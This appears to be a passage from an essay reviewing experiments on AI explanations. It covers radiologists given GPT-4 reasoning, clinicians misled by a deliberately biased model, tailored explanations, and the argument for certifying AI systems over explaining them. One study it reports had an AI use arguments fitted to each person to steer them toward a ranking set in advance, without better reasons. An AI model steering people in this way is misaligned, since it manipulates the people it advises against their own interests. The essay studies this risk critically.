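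Relying more on an AI system often doesn't make people more accurate. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), about 320 people saw an AI system's predictions either alone or with explanations written by a language model, ranging from neutral to extremely persuasive. The explanations had no significant effect on accuracy, but people followed the AI more often with the neutral ones than with predictions alone. In the fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the 208 participants found explanations helpful, especially when the AI was right or highly confident. Those who said they relied heavily on the AI tended to use its explanations, while the others tended to look at the underlying evidence. The experiment doesn't show whether explanations made people rely on the AI or whether people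 who already relied on it preferred explanations, but the result is a good reason to give people access to the evidence as well.

In the most encouraging recent study, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases each. Some worked alone, and the others had one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

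Part of the advantage may come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it just gave a diagnosis. The reasoning still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for this difference. But when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the doctors scored 94.0% with the reasoning and 89.6% with the plain diagnosis, and the reasoning no longer had a significant effect. This comparison leaves out the cases where the format mattered most, so it doesn't settle the question either.

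The ranked list is a better test of whether fitting explanations to people helps, because it mirrors how doctors normally work. Using it was not significantly better than working alone. When the top diagnosis was wrong, doctors adopted it in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with 25% to 31% for the plain diagnosis and 30% for the reasoning. The familiar format may have made the wrong answer easier to accept.

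Heatmaps have mixed results. The circuit-board study that Truss and colleagues used suggests that they can help a lot. But *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. Perhaps circuit-board inspectors benefit more because a heatmap shows them which component to check, and they can then see for themselves whether it is faulty. The review rated only eight studies, about one in six, at low risk of bias, so such comparisons between fields are tentative.

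### When the model is biased

An explanation would be especially valuable if it warned people that a model was wrong. A trial with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states tested whether explanations do this in 2022 and 2023. The clinicians used patients' symptoms, test results and chest X-rays to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused the patients' breathing to fail. They judged two cases without AI, then three with a standard model's predictions and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw images that marked the parts of the X-ray the model had used.

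Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how this changed, in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw explanations did 2.3 points better than those who did not, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). The trial therefore did not show that explanations protect clinicians, though they may help somewhat. Afroogh and colleagues cite the 9.1-point fall with explanations as evidence against them, but omit the larger fall without them. They are right that the explanations failed to correct the bias, but the trial does not suggest that explanations caused the harm.

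University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the images shown to clinicians marked irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To benefit from these marks, a clinician had to notice the bones, realise that they indicated age, and conclude that the model was using age where it shouldn't. A written warning that the model was unreliable for patients over 80 would have spared clinicians these steps. The trial did not test such a warning, but it would fit a clinician's purpose better than a marked image.

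Later evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians diagnosed rare blood diseases, then saw a language model's answer, and then its reasoning. When the answer was biased, their diagnoses often failed to improve or got worse, and the reasoning did not reduce this effect. The estimates of the effect's size are very imprecise. The reasoning was in ordinary language, unlike a heatmap, so readability alone does not seem to solve the problem.

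Experience with explanations can also lower people's enthusiasm. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians estimated the stage of a pregnancy from scans. Their average comfort with using such AI in practice fell from 4.30 to 3.50 out of 5 during the study. That would be a good outcome if they had expected too much at first.

### Comparisons of tailored and untailored explanations

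Few recent experiments compare a tailored explanation with an untailored one for the same task. Munduku and Negre (2026), in *Learning from How Users Interpret*, provide one of the cleanest comparisons, because they varied only the order of the sentences. First, 122 people wrote about four offers, such as a mobile-phone plan, and a program estimated which kinds of information each person focused on, such as price or travel. The same people then read recommendations for four events, including a film and a concert, each with a six-sentence explanation. After each text disappeared, they answered one question about a detail of the event and one that required combining at least two pieces of information.

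| Order of the sentences | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Based on the reader's own earlier texts | 86.5% |
| Based on another participant's texts | 66.0% |
| Based on the average of the other participants | 63.9% |
| Chosen by a language model that had the reader's profile | 73.0% |

The order did not significantly affect whether people accepted the recommendations. If the result holds, the bank could help an applicant by starting its letter with whatever she tends to look for, without changing a word. But an improvement of about 20 percentage points is surprisingly large for reordering six sentences, so other researchers should repeat the experiment before designers rely on it. The questions also tested whether people understood and remembered what they read about an event, not whether they understood how a recommender system works. Munduku and Negre fitted the texts to people's reading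 habits rather than their purposes.

Tailoring can also change decisions without improving them. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) had 240 people rank three shares that were about equally good investments, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. For some participants, it fitted its arguments to their circumstances and values while keeping the recommendation and the evidence the same. This tailoring raised the share of people who reconsidered their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%, and roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the AI's ranking. Fitting the AI's style of speech to their personality had no reliable effect.

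People noticed the tailored arguments and said they felt more influenced, but they did not rate the AI as more correct or more trustworthy. A survey of their opinions would have missed most of the effect. Since no ranking was clearly right, the AI had steered people without giving them better reasons. A bank could do the same by writing to an applicant with young children that the refusal protects her family from debt. The letter would suit her circumstances, but it might serve the bank's purpose instead of hers by discouraging her from checking the missed payment.

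People can't always tell who a tailored text is for. In a construction example in *Mind the Prompt* (2026), a language model wrote explanations for different kinds of reader, and participants matched only about half of them to the intended kind. A text can help its reader without looking tailored, but designers can't assume that telling a language model to write for a lay person has produced a different text.

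None of these experiments swaps explanations between people with different purposes, so it is plausible but untested that an applicant does better with an explanation designed for applicants than with one designed for auditors.

### The argument for verification instead

Afroogh and colleagues think the field should stop trying to give end-users post hoc explanations of complex models. They argue that such explanations can't be both truthful and useful. A faithful account of a deep neural network is too complicated for most people to follow, while a simple one leaves out or misrepresents what the network does. They consider the simple account dangerous because people come away believing that they understand the network.

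The experiments give this argument some support. Hong and Roth's participants became much more confident but hardly more accurate, and Shymanski and colleagues' participants were as satisfied with empty explanations as with informative ones. Afroogh and colleagues also describe chatbots that apologised for sexist answers. When the apology attributed the bias to the training data, people thought the chatbot was shifting the blame.

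They propose that people should rely on AI as they rely on medicines. People have safely taken acetaminophen, also called paracetamol, for more than a century, although scientists still don't fully understand how it works. They can rely on it because clinical tests have shown that it does. In the same way, experts could check an AI system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes and certify the system if it passes. Research on its inner workings would continue separately. Afroogh and colleagues set out four directions:

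- Interactive AI: communities of experts develop procedures for testing and certifying systems.
- AI epistemology: researchers work out the scientific foundations for knowledge gained from AI.
- User-sensible AI: developers build systems suited to the circumstances of particular groups of users, partly with experts as go-betweens.
- Model-centred interpretability: specialists study a model's workings faithfully, without presenting the results as explanations of the world.

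### Does verification answer the applicant's question?

Testing the system is the best way to answer some questions. A test on patients over 80 could have revealed the biased model's weakness before any clinician used it. The loan officer also needs test results to decide how much to rely on the formula, and no analysis of the weights can replace them.

A certificate is much less useful to the refused applicant. Suppose experts certify that 95% of the bank's refusals are correct. Of every 1,000 people it refuses, 50 should have got the loan, and she can't tell from the certificate whether she is one of them. Even if the formula is excellent, her file could be wrong, which she can discover only by checking the entries. Martens and colleagues distinguish asking why a system denied someone credit from asking why that person is not creditworthy. Verification helps with the second question, but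 answering the first requires facts about how the system handled her case.

Refusals are also hard to verify. A drug trial can follow patients who don't take the drug as well as those who do, but a bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. It therefore has no repayment record for people it refused because they scored below 6. To check its refusals directly, it would have to lend to some of those people.

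Afroogh and colleagues say that a system that was always right would need no explanation in practice. This seems true for someone who only wants to know whether to follow its advice, but it isn't true for the applicant. Even if the formula predicted repayment perfectly, she would still want to know what she could change before applying again, and whether it is fair to count years at an address. In the EU, the court ruling on credit scoring also means the bank couldn't send her a certificate instead of an explanation.

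The comparison with medicine is weaker than it looks, because people who take acetaminophen get specific information as well as a certificate. The leaflet gives a maximum dose and warns people with liver disease. If a patient reacts badly, a doctor can look for a cause in that patient, such as a second medicine that contains the same drug, without knowing exactly how acetaminophen relieves pain. The applicant wants something similar, a reliable account of what made the difference in her case, which someone could give without understanding everything about the system.

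### Does the dilemma hold?

The dilemma doesn't arise for simple models, which Afroogh and colleagues exclude from their argument. In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) imagine a clinic that uses a points rule to decide which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. An abnormal heart trace and raised troponin (a sign of heart damage) score 1 point each, and being over 65 scores 0.5. The clinic subtracts 1 point if the pain clearly has another cause. A patient needs 2 points to see the specialist that day. Someone over 65 with an abnormal trace has 1.5 points while the blood test is pending, and 2.5 if it shows raised troponin.

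The staff can read the whole rule, which is exactly what the clinic's system computes. Later in the scenario, the clinic uses a chatbot that gives fluent reasons for its recommendations. But when a doctor asks what would happen if only the troponin result changed, it replies that this "depends on the overall picture", which the doctor can't check. Pafla and colleagues conclude that a system is explainable when people can use its explanations to predict, check and challenge what it does. Their example is a thought experiment, but it shows that a useful explanation can be complete. For loans, readable models often perform about as well as opaque ones, so a bank may be able to avoid the dilemma by choosing a readable model.

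Even when a model is opaque, a partial explanation of it can be both readable and true. A counterfactual that a bank has checked by rerunning the model is an example, however much it omits. Such explanations are a problem for the argument, because Afroogh and colleagues treat leaving something out and getting it wrong as the same kind of failure.

The applicant could still draw a false conclusion from the explanation. If she learned that a neural network would have approved her on an income of 40,000, she might assume that 45,000 would also have been enough, which may not be true. So readable explanations can mislead people, but this does not show that all of them are unfaithful.

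Afroogh and colleagues also accept much of the case for giving different people different explanations. They say that developers benefit from details of the algorithm, that experts need to judge a system's behaviour by the standards of their profession, and that end-users need results they can act on. They cite an analysis of 34 XAI systems which found that interactive explanations helped people most but were the least used. Their user-sensible AI would suit particular communities, and experts would help people who can't assess a system themselves.

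A bank could follow this proposal by having its formula certified and giving each refused applicant a case worker like the ones Huang and Grote propose. The case worker would give the applicant an explanation fitted to her purpose, in conversation instead of by letter. To test whether this works better, the bank could compare how many planted errors people find with the case worker, with the letter and with the certificate alone.
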